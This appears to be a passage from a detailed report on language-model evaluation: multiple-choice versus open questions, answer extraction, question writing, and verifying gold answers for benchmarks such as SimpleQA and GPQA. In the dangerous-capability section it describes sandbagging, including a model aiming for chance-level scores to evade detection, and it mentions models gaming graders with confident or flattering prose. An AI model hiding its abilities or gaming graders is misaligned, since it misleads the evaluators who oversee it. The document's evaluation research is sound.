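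Chandak and colleagues compared 136 pairs of models, against 15 in the news study, so they were bound to have more pairs with close scores. Their models also differed more in training, and reasoning models gain more from answer options than others do. The kind of question probably matters too. More than 70% of the errors in the main news study came from finding the wrong source or no useful source, and a chatbot with poor search does badly in either format. Physics and chemistry problems give models more chances to work backward from the options, which some models do better than others.

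On questions about images, the agreement between model rankings with and without options varies widely. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ranked seven models in both formats on three sets of such questions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values for the three sets were 0.67, 0.52 and 0.09. Seven models make 21 pairs, so 0.52 means that the two rankings put about five pairs in opposite orders. A language model graded the free answers, and the researchers didn't systematically check its grades, so some of the disagreement may be grading error.

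Some evidence also supports multiple-choice rankings. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to catch models that rely only on clues in the options. None of the twelve models they tested did so reliably when the question was visible too, and they concluded that such clues can't be the only reason models rank high. Models may still combine the question with the options, which Raman and colleagues later found to be a large part of the gain.

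A model with a big lead on multiple-choice questions will therefore usually keep it when the options are removed, but a small lead may disappear. The drops in the news study differed by up to 11 points between chatbots. If drops vary that much among models of similar ability, a five-point lead on multiple choice is weak evidence of which model writes better answers.

Multiple choice is even less reliable for finding out which questions a model can answer than for ranking models, which requires only total scores. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, both with options and with free answers. The two sets of results agreed poorly (Scott's π was 0.26), and 85% of the disagreements were problems that the model got right only with options. Chandak and colleagues also showed the model one option at a time, so that it had to accept the right one and reject each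 of the others. Its total was then about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, but π was still only 0.43 because the model often succeeded on different problems in the two formats.

### Reading the letter

Grading multiple-choice answers can now take some judgement, because models usually reason in writing first and a person or program has to find the chosen letter in the text. The standard defence of multiple choice, that grading takes no judgement, was true when models output only a letter.

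*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. Four people read 1,000 responses by eight small models to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and noted which option, if any, each response gave. The paper then compared three automatic methods with these human readings. One searches for fixed patterns such as "The answer is C". Another ignores the written response and takes the letter that the model gives the highest probability as its next word. The third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives each method's agreement with the human readings as Cohen's κ.

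| Method | No instructions on format | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Most probable letter | 0.75 | cannot be used | 0.94 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Another person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When models reasoned step by step, the patterns found no answer in 8.2% of responses, and in 11.3% of those to science and mathematics questions. These misses were enough to change the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. When the patterns were used for scoring, models scored 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% when they had to answer in a fixed format, so reasoning seemed to make no difference. When xFinder was used instead, reasoning raised the score from 58.0% to 60.3%.

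Some responses to multiple-choice questions have no clear answer to extract. When asked on which continent archaeologists have found most of the Venus figurines, one model explained that it was Europe, which was option A, but then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". A program that extracts the final letter would mark this wrong, while a generous reader might mark it right. Molfese and colleagues' annotators treated such contradictions as invalid. This is a convention about what counts as an answer, and graders of free responses have to adopt similar ones.

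xFinder was bad at noticing contradictions. When Molfese and colleagues gave it 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, the larger version flagged only 1.9% as invalid. It also sometimes solved the question itself when a response hadn't settled on an option.

Scoring a multiple-choice question by the model's most probable letter avoids having to interpret its written answer, but the model might write a different letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that when the two differ, the written answer is less affected by rewording the question.

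Molfese and colleagues tested only models with one to eight billion parameters, and larger ones follow formatting instructions more reliably, but the problem remains. In the main news study, chatbots had to put their letter between set tags and got up to three more attempts if they failed. Even so, in 137 of the 1,497 errors (9.2%), the chatbot had found the right information but garbled the answer. That is only about 1% of all responses, which is small next to the disagreements that free answers can cause. Grading multiple choice therefore still takes some judgement, though little. A careful evaluator will check a sample of the extracted letters by hand, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any automatic parsing, and report unreadable responses separately from wrong ones.

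### Repeatable, and hard to talk round

Changing the layout of a multiple-choice test can change its results. Rosenthal and colleagues formatted the same options in 48 ways, varying the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separators between options. They controlled for the order of the options, a known source of bias. On one set of questions, a change of layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points.

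Punctuation affects scores partly because models read text in chunks called tokens. Some models merge an opening bracket with the letter after it, so that "(A" becomes one token, and the model then has to reply with a token for "A" that never appeared in the question. Newer models are less affected, but GPT-5.2-mini still scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on another set of questions, depending on the layout. Two laboratories can therefore get different scores from the same questions if they punctuate them differently, so a published result should include the exact layout.

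The best argument for multiple choice may be that a model can't raise its score with confident or flattering prose if a program just compares two letters. A language model that grades free answers might accept a vague response, or one that lists several answers in case one matches. Chandak and colleagues didn't test their graders against such tricks. They suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside the open ones, so that a model that does well only when a language model grades it arouses suspicion. But a model that is better at writing answers than at picking them would show the same pattern, so somebody would still have to read its responses. Multiple choice also loses this protection if a language model extracts the letter, because the extractor has to interpret what the tested model wrote.

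Scoring open-ended answers no longer adds much to the cost of an evaluation, because a capable model can cheaply compare them with gold answers. Writing and checking the questions usually costs more. Many existing multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so a team that wants open questions may have to write new ones.

### What evaluators use now

A few years ago most well-known evaluations used multiple choice. In a position paper, Balepur and colleagues found that it made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 79% of those in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking, but 32% of those in HELM, a broad suite from Stanford.

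Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows how far practice has moved away from multiple choice. The company's index combines several evaluations into one score for each model. None of the nine evaluations in version 5.0, from October 2026, is multiple choice. The multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are on its list of legacy evaluations.

Open questions fill only part of that space. Two components, AA-Omniscience (3,000 questions) and HLE-Diamond (1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam), consist of open questions and together make up 25% of the index. A third, worth 5%, requires free-form answers about long documents, and a language model grades the answers with a rubric. CritPt, worth 10%, requires numbers, formulas or short programs as answers. Most of the remaining weight goes to practical work such as changing code, operating a computer terminal or producing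 business documents.

The main reason for the change may have been that strong models were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests, which made them hard to tell apart, rather than that the options contained clues. Artificial Analysis also still runs a multiple-choice image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, outside the index.

### Matching the format to the purpose

Multiple choice suits developers who track a model during training, because they need to measure the same thing many times. It is especially useful early on, when a model may recognise a right answer before it can write a clear one. Later, the scores can mislead, because models trained to reason get better at using the answer options. If a model's score rises on a multiple-choice test but stays flat on a small open-ended one, the rise probably comes from better use of the options.

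Estimating how a model will perform in use requires open questions, but removing the options isn't enough to make a test realistic. Suzgun and colleagues think their free-response scores still overestimate performance in ordinary use, because their questions were precisely worded and gave the date. When they added a subtle false premise to questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. For most of them, this drop was larger than the one from removing the options.

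Multiple choice can be the better format for ruling out a dangerous ability, because missing the ability is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a safety team wants to show that a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. Options usually make questions easier, so a score near chance on a well-made multiple-choice test is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge tested, as long as the scoring program read the model's answer letters correctly and the model was trying. A low score on open questions is weaker evidence, because the questions may have been vague or the grader may have rejected correct answers.

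Multiple choice also gives some protection against a model that hides what it knows. A model that guesses among four options would score about 25%, so a score far below that would show that the model can recognise the right answers and is avoiding them. A model that aims for exactly 25% would escape this check. Open questions don't allow the check, because a model that doesn't know the answers can score close to zero.

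A high multiple-choice score is much less conclusive than a low one. The model may have eliminated wrong options without being able to explain a single step unaided, and the team needs open questions to find out. Strong models will often score high, so multiple choice works best as a first screen. A model that also does well on the open questions then needs testing on practical tasks, because a correct answer about a laboratory method doesn't show that the model can give useful help in a laboratory.

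| Purpose | Format to choose | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking training | Multiple choice in a fixed layout, plus a small open set | Gains that appear only with options |
| Ranking models | Open questions; multiple choice is enough if the leads are large | Close scores, and models trained in different ways |
| Estimating performance in use | Open questions modelled on real requests, including some that need long answers | Questions that are tidier than real ones |
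| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Multiple choice as a screen, then open questions and practical tasks | Unreadable answers, and models that aren't trying |

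## Writing questions whose free answers can be checked

Gemma's mistake in the nitrogen problem was partly due to the question's wording. The problem asks for the "total change in entropy", meaning the gas and its surroundings together, but a reader could easily take it to mean the gas alone. The options gave some sign that this reading was wrong, because its answer, 2.88, wasn't among them. An open question has no options, so its wording has to rule out the wrong reading. A clearer version would ask for the combined change in the entropy of the gas and its surroundings, in joules per kelvin. That wording also makes the question easier and changes what it tests, since remembering to include the surroundings was half the problem.

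A gold answer can determine whether a response is correct only if the question is specific and either has one correct answer, ignoring differences in wording, or comes with a complete list of correct answers. A question is specific if someone who knows the subject can tell, without seeing any options, what kind of answer to give, in what unit and in how much detail. The list must be complete because a grader can only check whether the response R matches something in G, the set of stored gold answers. This is equivalent to checking whether R is in A(Q), the set of correct answers, only if G covers all of A(Q). Otherwise, a model can answer correctly and be marked wrong.

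### Rewriting a "which of the following" question

The question "Which of the following cities has hosted the Summer Olympics?" works as multiple choice with the options Athens, Cairo, Istanbul and Lagos, where the answer is Athens. Without the options, "the following" refers to nothing. Rewording the question as "Which city has hosted the Summer Olympics?" fixes the grammar but allows more than twenty correct answers. A grader with "Athens" as the gold answer will mark a model wrong for correctly answering "Tokyo".

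Adding a date narrows the question to one event, as in "Where did the 2004 Summer Olympics take place?" But "Greece" and "Athens" are both still correct, because the question doesn't specify the level of detail, and some of the football matches took place in other Greek cities. "Which city was the official host of the 2004 Summer Olympics?" passes both tests, but it checks whether a model can match a city to a year, while the original checked whether it could tell a host city from three cities that have never been one.

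Some multiple-choice questions cannot be turned into free-answer questions. If the original had asked which city has never hosted the Games, almost any city would be a correct free answer. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 medical multiple-choice questions for conversion. The model had to flag questions that ask for the one false or excluded item, questions whose options refer to one another (such as "both A and C"), and entries that only label a body part and ask nothing.

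### Rules for question writers

People who write new questions can design them to pass both tests. Wei and colleagues told SimpleQA's writers to specify the kind of answer they wanted, for example by asking "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Answers also had to stay the same over time. Writers could not get around this rule by adding "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought that would make the questions contrived. The benchmark therefore leaves out many facts that people want to know precisely because they change. ChatGPT screened the drafts for missing units, changeable answers and multiple answers, and the writers revised the questions it flagged.

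*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built a set of factual questions, which had 6,000 items at the time. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the vague ones. The first two examples in the table come from Wei and colleagues and the other two from Jackson and colleagues.

| What was missing | Before | After |
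|---|---|---|
| Kind of answer | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? (Chicago, or a law firm) | In which city did they meet? |
| Date | Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Who is her partner in season 13? |
| Scope | Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed it? |
| Context | Which error appears in the example of super.prop? | Which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop? |

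Numerical questions also need to specify a unit and a level of precision. Jackson and colleagues, for example, ask for the heating value of coal coke "in million Btu per short ton (to one decimal place)". The gold answer is 24.8, and a model that answers 25 gets only partial credit, which is fair because the question specified the precision.

Adding detail to a question reduces the number of correct answers, but someone still has to confirm that only one is left. The revised legal question works only if the Privy Council decided exactly one such case in 2020, and the wording can't guarantee that.

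Questions written from documents often have the fault in the table's last row, because the writer has the text in view and forgets that the reader doesn't. Jackson and colleagues' agent dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since it tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently check each machine-written question for a benchmark of engineering knowledge, and either expert could veto it. They removed 745 of about 45,500 questions because nobody could answer them without the source document.

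Flawed questions get through even when the rules are strict. Wei and colleagues later found a SimpleQA question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance. Another asked about the showing of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. At one stage of their clean-up, Haas and colleagues reviewed the 1,218 remaining questions and removed 101 that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one answer supported by the sources. They also corrected gold answers that gave more or less of a date than the question asked for.

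### Converting multiple-choice sets

Existing multiple-choice benchmarks contain thousands of questions with answers. Chandak and colleagues deleted the options from such questions, used the right one as the gold answer, and discarded those that failed either test.

The researchers started with MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored each one from 1 to 10 for whether it could be answered without its options, and about 5,500 scored 8 or more. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of them independently rated each question from 1 to 5 for specificity and for having a single answer. They marked a question down if it was unclear what format or level of detail the answer needed, and kept the 493 questions that both raters passed on both criteria. For the much smaller GPQA-Diamond, they skipped the model's filter and rated all 198 questions by hand.

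Raman and colleagues used simple text rules instead. They removed every question containing a phrase that referred to the answer options, such as "which of the following", and every question that didn't end in a full stop or question mark, such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be".

| Set | Filter | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | about 12,000 | about 5,500 | 46% |
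| MMLU-Pro, sample of the 5,500 | Two people | 800 | 493 | 62% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Two people | 198 | 126 | 64% |
| MMLU-Pro | Text rules | 12,032 | 7,130 | 59% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the full loss. If people had accepted 62% of all 5,500 questions, about 3,400 would have remained, or 28% of the original set. This estimate is rough because the sample had a different mix of subjects from the 5,500, but it still suggests that many of the 7,130 questions that passed the text rules would fail a human check.

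Text rules can discard usable questions and keep unusable ones. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they probably threw out questions that could have been converted. They also kept some that can't be graded as free text. One asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment. Several options say "state law" but give different reasons, so "state law" alone can't be marked right or wrong. No text rule could tell from the wording of "Which city has hosted the Summer Olympics?" that it has more than twenty answers.

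Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering often have a number as their answer, so they tend to remain. In MMLU-Pro, the numbers of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply. Suppose that a model gets 80% of science questions right and 50% of law and history questions. It scores 65% if the two groups are equally large, but 74% if filtering leaves four science questions for every one in law or history, even though its accuracy in each group is the same.

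An evaluator can reweight the subjects to their original shares, but this doesn't fully undo the selection. The remaining law questions are those with a definite answer, and a model may do much better on them than on the disputed points that make up a good deal of law.

Skipping the filter isn't safe either, even for a team that only wants to rank models. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such a team might tolerate unanswerable questions as noise, but when they ranked models themselves, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro questions and not on the filtered ones. Vague questions evidently lower some models' scores more than others'.

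Rewriting could recover some of the lost material, but it also introduces errors. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, took questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and kept those that at least three of four language models judged suitable. The models then rewrote the remaining 11,842 questions in several formats, including open questions, and reviewed one another's work. When people checked a sample, 97.83% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, but only 91.67% kept the original answer and only 90.67% could be understood on their own.

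About one rewrite in twelve (8%) had the wrong gold answer after passing every automatic check. That rate also covers reworded multiple-choice and true-or-false versions, so the rate for open questions alone could be higher or lower. An error rate of 8% is larger than the gap between many pairs of competing models, so a benchmark built this way would need a person to check every question.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, oppose all conversion of multiple-choice questions, arguing that it discards distractors that experts designed around common confusions and that rewriting can change a question's meaning. They trained two small models on medical questions and tested them on five benchmarks. Training on questions rewritten by a model gave average scores about half a point lower than training on filtered questions with the options removed,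 which is weak evidence against rewriting. Their study is also about training rather than evaluation. Losing the distractors matters less in evaluation, where the aim is to find out what a model answers without being shown options.

### Questions with several right answers

A grader can still check a question with several right answers if the gold answers include all of them. "Name an Australian city that hosted the Summer Olympics before 2020" has two right answers, Melbourne and Sydney. The date keeps this list complete even after 2032, when Brisbane is due to host. Because the question asks for only one city, the grader doesn't have to decide how much credit to give an incomplete list.

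Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a benchmark called MACE on this principle. Its 12,000 questions cover subjects such as prizes, political offices and rivers, and each has one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a given award in a given range of years, and widening the range adds correct answers without changing the rest of the wording.

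The facts came mostly from Wikidata, a public database with many gaps, so the researchers looked for signs that a record was complete. They kept an award only if it went to one person a year and no year was missing from the record, and a river only if it was linked to no more than six countries. Two annotators then independently checked whether each fact was true, whether each list contained every valid answer and whether the names matched the right entries. They settled disagreements by discussion or with the help of a senior annotator. The researchers then rechecked random samples of 50 items per subject until they found no errors in a full round, which took two rounds.

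The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.94, but this doesn't prove that the lists are complete. Both annotators checked the entries against Wikidata's records and could have missed the same gap. Some of the questions are also not specific enough. One template asks for a country where a language "was predominantly spoken by native speakers", without giving a date or a minimum number of speakers.

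If the list of accepted answers is incomplete, a model can lose points for correct answers that the list's makers missed. Suppose a question has six correct answers and the list holds four. A model that picks at random among all six is always right but scores 67% on average. A weaker model that gives only the two most famous answers, both on the list, scores 100%. This may be a real problem for strong models, because Wang and colleagues found that larger models spread their responses over more of the correct answers than smaller ones did.

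Even when the list of correct answers is complete, the number of answers on it affects the score. Llama-3.1-70B got 48.0% of the single-answer questions right and 61.7% of those with six answers. An evaluation that includes both kinds should report them separately, because a change in their proportions could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's performance.

For many questions, nobody could list every acceptable answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of naming a great scientist in 2025. Such questions need a rubric or a human reader, or have to be left out.

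### Are short answers really open?

One objection to leaving such questions out is that the remaining ones don't represent ordinary chatbot use. A question with one short answer is open in form, since the model has to write something, but most requests to chatbots are of other kinds, and even the factual ones are often vague. For example, if someone asks where the Obamas met, a good reply might mention both the city and the law firm. The two tests exclude vague questions like this, along with much of law and history.

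Wei and colleagues concede most of this, and write that they "sidestep the open-endedness of language models" on purpose. They argue that a narrow measurement is worth having if people can trust it. If two models differ by ten points on well-checked short questions, the higher-scoring model recalls more of those facts. On a broad test with loose grading, the same gap could come from the grader preferring one model's writing style.

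That is a good defence of the measurement, but it doesn't justify every use of the score, since accuracy on short answers may not carry over to long ones. A low score is probably more informative than a high one. A model that gets the basic facts of a subject wrong is unlikely to write a reliable report on it, although it might manage by avoiding the facts it doesn't know. Even if a model gets them right, it may still combine them badly, leave out what matters or give poor advice. A company that presents a high SimpleQA score as proof of general reliability is therefore overclaiming, because the score is evidence only of how well the model recalls short facts.

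An evaluation can include both short-answer and rubric-graded questions if it keeps their scores separate. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science, has a public set of 100 olympiad-style problems with short answers and 60 research tasks that graders mark with rubrics. Its makers required at least two independent reviews of each research task but only one of each short-answer problem, partly because they considered rubrics a "more imprecise" way of grading.

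## Producing and verifying gold answers

Even when a question is clearly worded, someone has to find its answer and someone else has to check it. SimpleQA is a useful example because OpenAI described each stage of this work in 2024 and then measured how many errors remained.

### Choosing the people

The writers and checkers can be experts in the subject or generalists trained for the job. OpenAI hired what it calls AI trainers, who browsed the web for facts. That was enough for a question like "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno), because any careful reader can look up the name. But a generalist will often miss a factual error on a reputable page, and couldn't check a derivation in quantum mechanics.

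Experts cost more than crowd workers and are harder to recruit, but they seem to be more consistent. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did when both groups labelled texts under the same guidelines. Language models also matched the experts' majority label more closely when given guidelines that the researchers had revised over several rounds. Some apparent mistakes therefore come from unclear instructions, and replacing the annotators won't fix them.

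A degree doesn't show that someone will do this work carefully, so some projects test their annotators first. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, annotators had to agree with an expert gold standard on at least 80% of 30 trial items. This is a coarse test, because someone whose long-run agreement rate is only 70% still has about a one in six chance of passing.

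### Writing the first answer

The trainer who wrote a SimpleQA question also wrote its answer and linked to a web page that supported it. To show that the question was hard, the trainer then marked four responses from OpenAI's models and had to write a new question if none was wrong.

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of wrong gold answers. If the gold answer is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, so the question nearly always passes the filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong gold answer, and the filter keeps all 5 along with half of the other 95. The share of wrong gold answers then rises from 5% to about 9.5%. A project that uses this filter should check the gold answers afterward, as OpenAI did.

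### Getting a second answer

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. Answering blind takes longer than reviewing an existing answer, and it doesn't work when a question is too hard to solve twice.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that require long web searches. A separate group of people tried to solve them, with instructions to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and solved 31%. Keeping only the questions they solved would have removed more than two thirds of the benchmark, mostly the hardest questions. Their failures also gave no evidence about whether the gold answers were right.

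For questions like these, it makes sense to show the reviewer the answer. Finding a person who fits five obscure clues may take a day, while confirming that a named person fits them takes minutes. But the reviewer can easily miss a second person who also fits, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look for one.

A compromise is to have the checker write down an answer before seeing the proposed one. The checker can then admit a mistake or explain why the proposed answer is wrong, so the project gets both an independent answer and a comment on the original.

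### Settling disagreements

OpenAI used ChatGPT to compare the two trainers' answers. Wrongly treating different answers as a match is the more serious error, because it may leave a bad question in the benchmark, while wrongly treating matching answers as different only removes a sound one.

Questions on which the two trainers gave different answers were dropped. This is quick and needs no further judgement, but it also discards questions that only the first trainer answered correctly, which will often be the harder ones. The alternative is to adjudicate, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report their annotation work, describes several ways to do so. Researchers may take a majority vote, ask an expert or another annotator to decide, or have the annotators discuss the item until they agree. Some instead keep the disagreement and record the share of people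 who gave each answer.

Discussion has an advantage over voting when the usual mistake is to overlook something. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts independently labelled texts without seeing the original label or a model's prediction, then discussed the cases where they disagreed and resolved nearly all of them. In 69.3% of the label changes, an expert who had seen no contradiction in a text came to accept that there was one. A majority vote among three people would miss any contradiction that two of them had overlooked. But in a discussion, a confident person may persuade a colleague who was right, so it helps to keep the answers from before the discussion.

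### When two people share a source

When two people agree on an answer, a careless mistake is unlikely, because both would have to make the same one. Suppose each trainer slips on 5% of questions, and on another 2% the web page they both read is wrong. In 1,000 questions, both will slip on only two or three, and seldom in the same way, so comparing their answers removes nearly all the slips. But they will agree on all 20 wrong answers taken from web pages, and a third person who reads the same pages won't catch them either.

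This was a concern for SimpleQA because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues' two-website rule helps, but both trainers could still have relied on Wikipedia if one of them added a link to a second site, which might itself have copied Wikipedia. The next most common source was Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans.

Sources sometimes conflict without anyone noticing. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If both trainers take the date from Wikipedia, their answers agree, and nobody finds the conflict unless someone happens to check History.com.

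A stricter procedure would bar the second person from using the same website as the first, or require both to check the original record. For example, one SimpleQA question asks when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold. The RIAA's own records are better evidence for that date than any number of pages repeating it.

### A third answer for a sample

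After the second check, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The model grader marked 94.4% of these answers as matching the stored ones. Wei and colleagues then read the other 56.

| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected an answer that did match | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
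| The question or its gold answer had a real fault | 28 |

Half of the mismatches came from mistakes by the grader or the third trainer, and the other half came from faulty questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates an error rate of about 3%, based on the 2.8% of questions with real faults. Sampling error alone could shift that estimate by about one percentage point in either direction.

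The estimate is probably too low, though. Wei and colleagues say that it assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer. That assumption has some support, since they disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300 graded model responses they read by hand. The larger problem is that the method counts a question as faulty only if the third trainer gave a different answer. It therefore misses cases where all three trainers relied on the same wrong page or read an ambiguous question the same way. Haas and colleagues later found enough wrong answers and other problems to build a corrected version.

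Rechecking a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. At an error rate of 2.8%, about 93 of the 3,326 questions outside the sample would be faulty, and nobody would know which ones. Collecting a third answer for every question would expose many of them, but it would cost more than four times as much as the sample. A small sample can also make the error rate look lower than it is. If a team rechecks 50 questions and finds no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

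### Keeping a record of doubt

Some doubt about a gold answer usually remains, and the answer alone doesn't convey it. The project should store each person's answer and sources, whether the second person worked blind, and how they settled any difference. Then someone who suspects an error can check whether both people relied on the same page.

If experts still disagree after discussion, the project can drop the question or publish it marked as disputed. Evaluators can then calculate scores with and without the disputed questions. If 30 of 1,000 questions are disputed, they could change a model's score by up to three percentage points, enough to reverse a one-point lead.

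### GPQA's experts and non-experts

GPQA's answers were harder to verify than OpenAI's, because its graduate-level science questions were meant to have answers that nobody could simply look up. An expert wrote each question, and two validators from the same field tried to answer it. The writer could use the first validator's comments to revise the question before the second saw it.

Across all the questions collected, these experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The makers read the comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of these cases the expert had acknowledged or described making a mistake. Counting those as agreement raises the figure to about 74%. The remaining 26% aren't all faulty questions, because two chemists may share little specialist knowledge, and an expert can be wrong without realising it.

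For the 198-question Diamond set, the makers kept only questions that both experts had answered correctly, or that one had answered correctly while the other had made a clear mistake. Because this selection favored questions the experts got right, their accuracy on the Diamond set must be higher than the 65% they scored on the whole collection. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* mistakenly gives 65% as the Diamond figure.

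Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question, with access to the web, and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on it. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This check shows that the questions require expertise, but it does little to confirm that the gold answers are right, because non-experts would also tend to miss an obscure question whose gold answer was wrong.

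GPQA's validation is weaker for use without the options because experts checked the questions in multiple-choice form. An expert who guesses will match the writer's answer a quarter of the time, whereas two people who write the same unusual answer have rarely both guessed it. Options can also hide a fault in the question. One GPQA question about quantum computing described a quantum state where it should have described a channel, and it contained a wrong formula. Experts could still find the intended answer by checking which option met certain general conditions. Without the options, someone using the formula might have reached a different answer.

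Even so, most of the Diamond answers are probably right. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now gives the same answer on 96.3% of the questions. That isn't conclusive, because a model may have been trained on the published answers or learned to predict question writers' mistakes.

### When a model writes the first draft

A language model can write the questions and answers in place of the first trainer, with people checking them afterwards. *ProMQA* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2024) used this method for questions about videos of people cooking. A typical question is what the cook should do next, so the model being tested has to work out from the video which steps of the recipe are already complete.

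GPT-4o wrote the drafts from text, without watching the videos. It received the relevant part of the recipe and labels for each step and mistake, which people had made for an earlier project. In a trial, an annotator approved 71% of the questions it wrote this way, but only 43% of those it wrote from still images from the video and the whole recipe. The drafting model therefore had an easier task than the models that would take the test, and its answers were based on what people had seen in the videos.

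Two annotators then independently checked each of 500 drafts. They first decided whether the question was valid. If it was, they saw the model's answers, judged them and added any correct ones that were missing. A sixth team member, who had helped write the guidelines, resolved disagreements and checked every example with an added answer. The team kept 401 questions, and the human additions increased the number of answers by about half. Without those additions, a grader would have rejected many correct responses.

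Hasegawa and colleagues put drafting at $5 and half an hour, compared with an estimated $800 and 40 hours for people. They extrapolated the estimate for people from one annotator who wrote 50 questions in four hours. The comparison leaves out verification, which takes people's time in either case, so the ratio of total costs for the finished dataset is much smaller than 160 to 1.

People reject far more drafts in some projects. For *MER-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about reinterpreting upsetting memes more positively, annotators kept 3,117 of 6,695 candidates, or 47%. The team recorded whether annotators accepted each candidate unchanged, made minor revisions, rewrote it or removed it. Such records are useful because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything unchanged may not be reading closely. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because good drafts also raise it.

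Other pipelines save more human work by sending people only the doubtful cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, had several models label the values that people and institutions expressed in news stories. They kept the labels the models strongly agreed on, had a model recheck the rest against the text, and sent people only the cases that were still unresolved. This makes a dataset with 168,061 labels affordable, but nobody looks for errors that the models share. By the definition used here, the labels that no person checked aren't human-verified.

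People still find many problems after automatic filtering. To build MACE, the set of questions with several right answers, Wang and colleagues used rules about popularity and format to remove 92.4% of the subjects they had collected. Ten experts then audited the rest, removing 19% of them and completing lists of answers.

### How often reviewers accept a bad draft

A reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it without doing the work that would expose a mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly a model's suggestions affect people's judgements. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

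In the main experiment, on conversations about health and vaccines in New York, people who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81–87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this. The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

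The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those from unaided people and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Drafting labels with one model and testing another may not remove this advantage. Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided people's labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so the two models tended to make similar choices.

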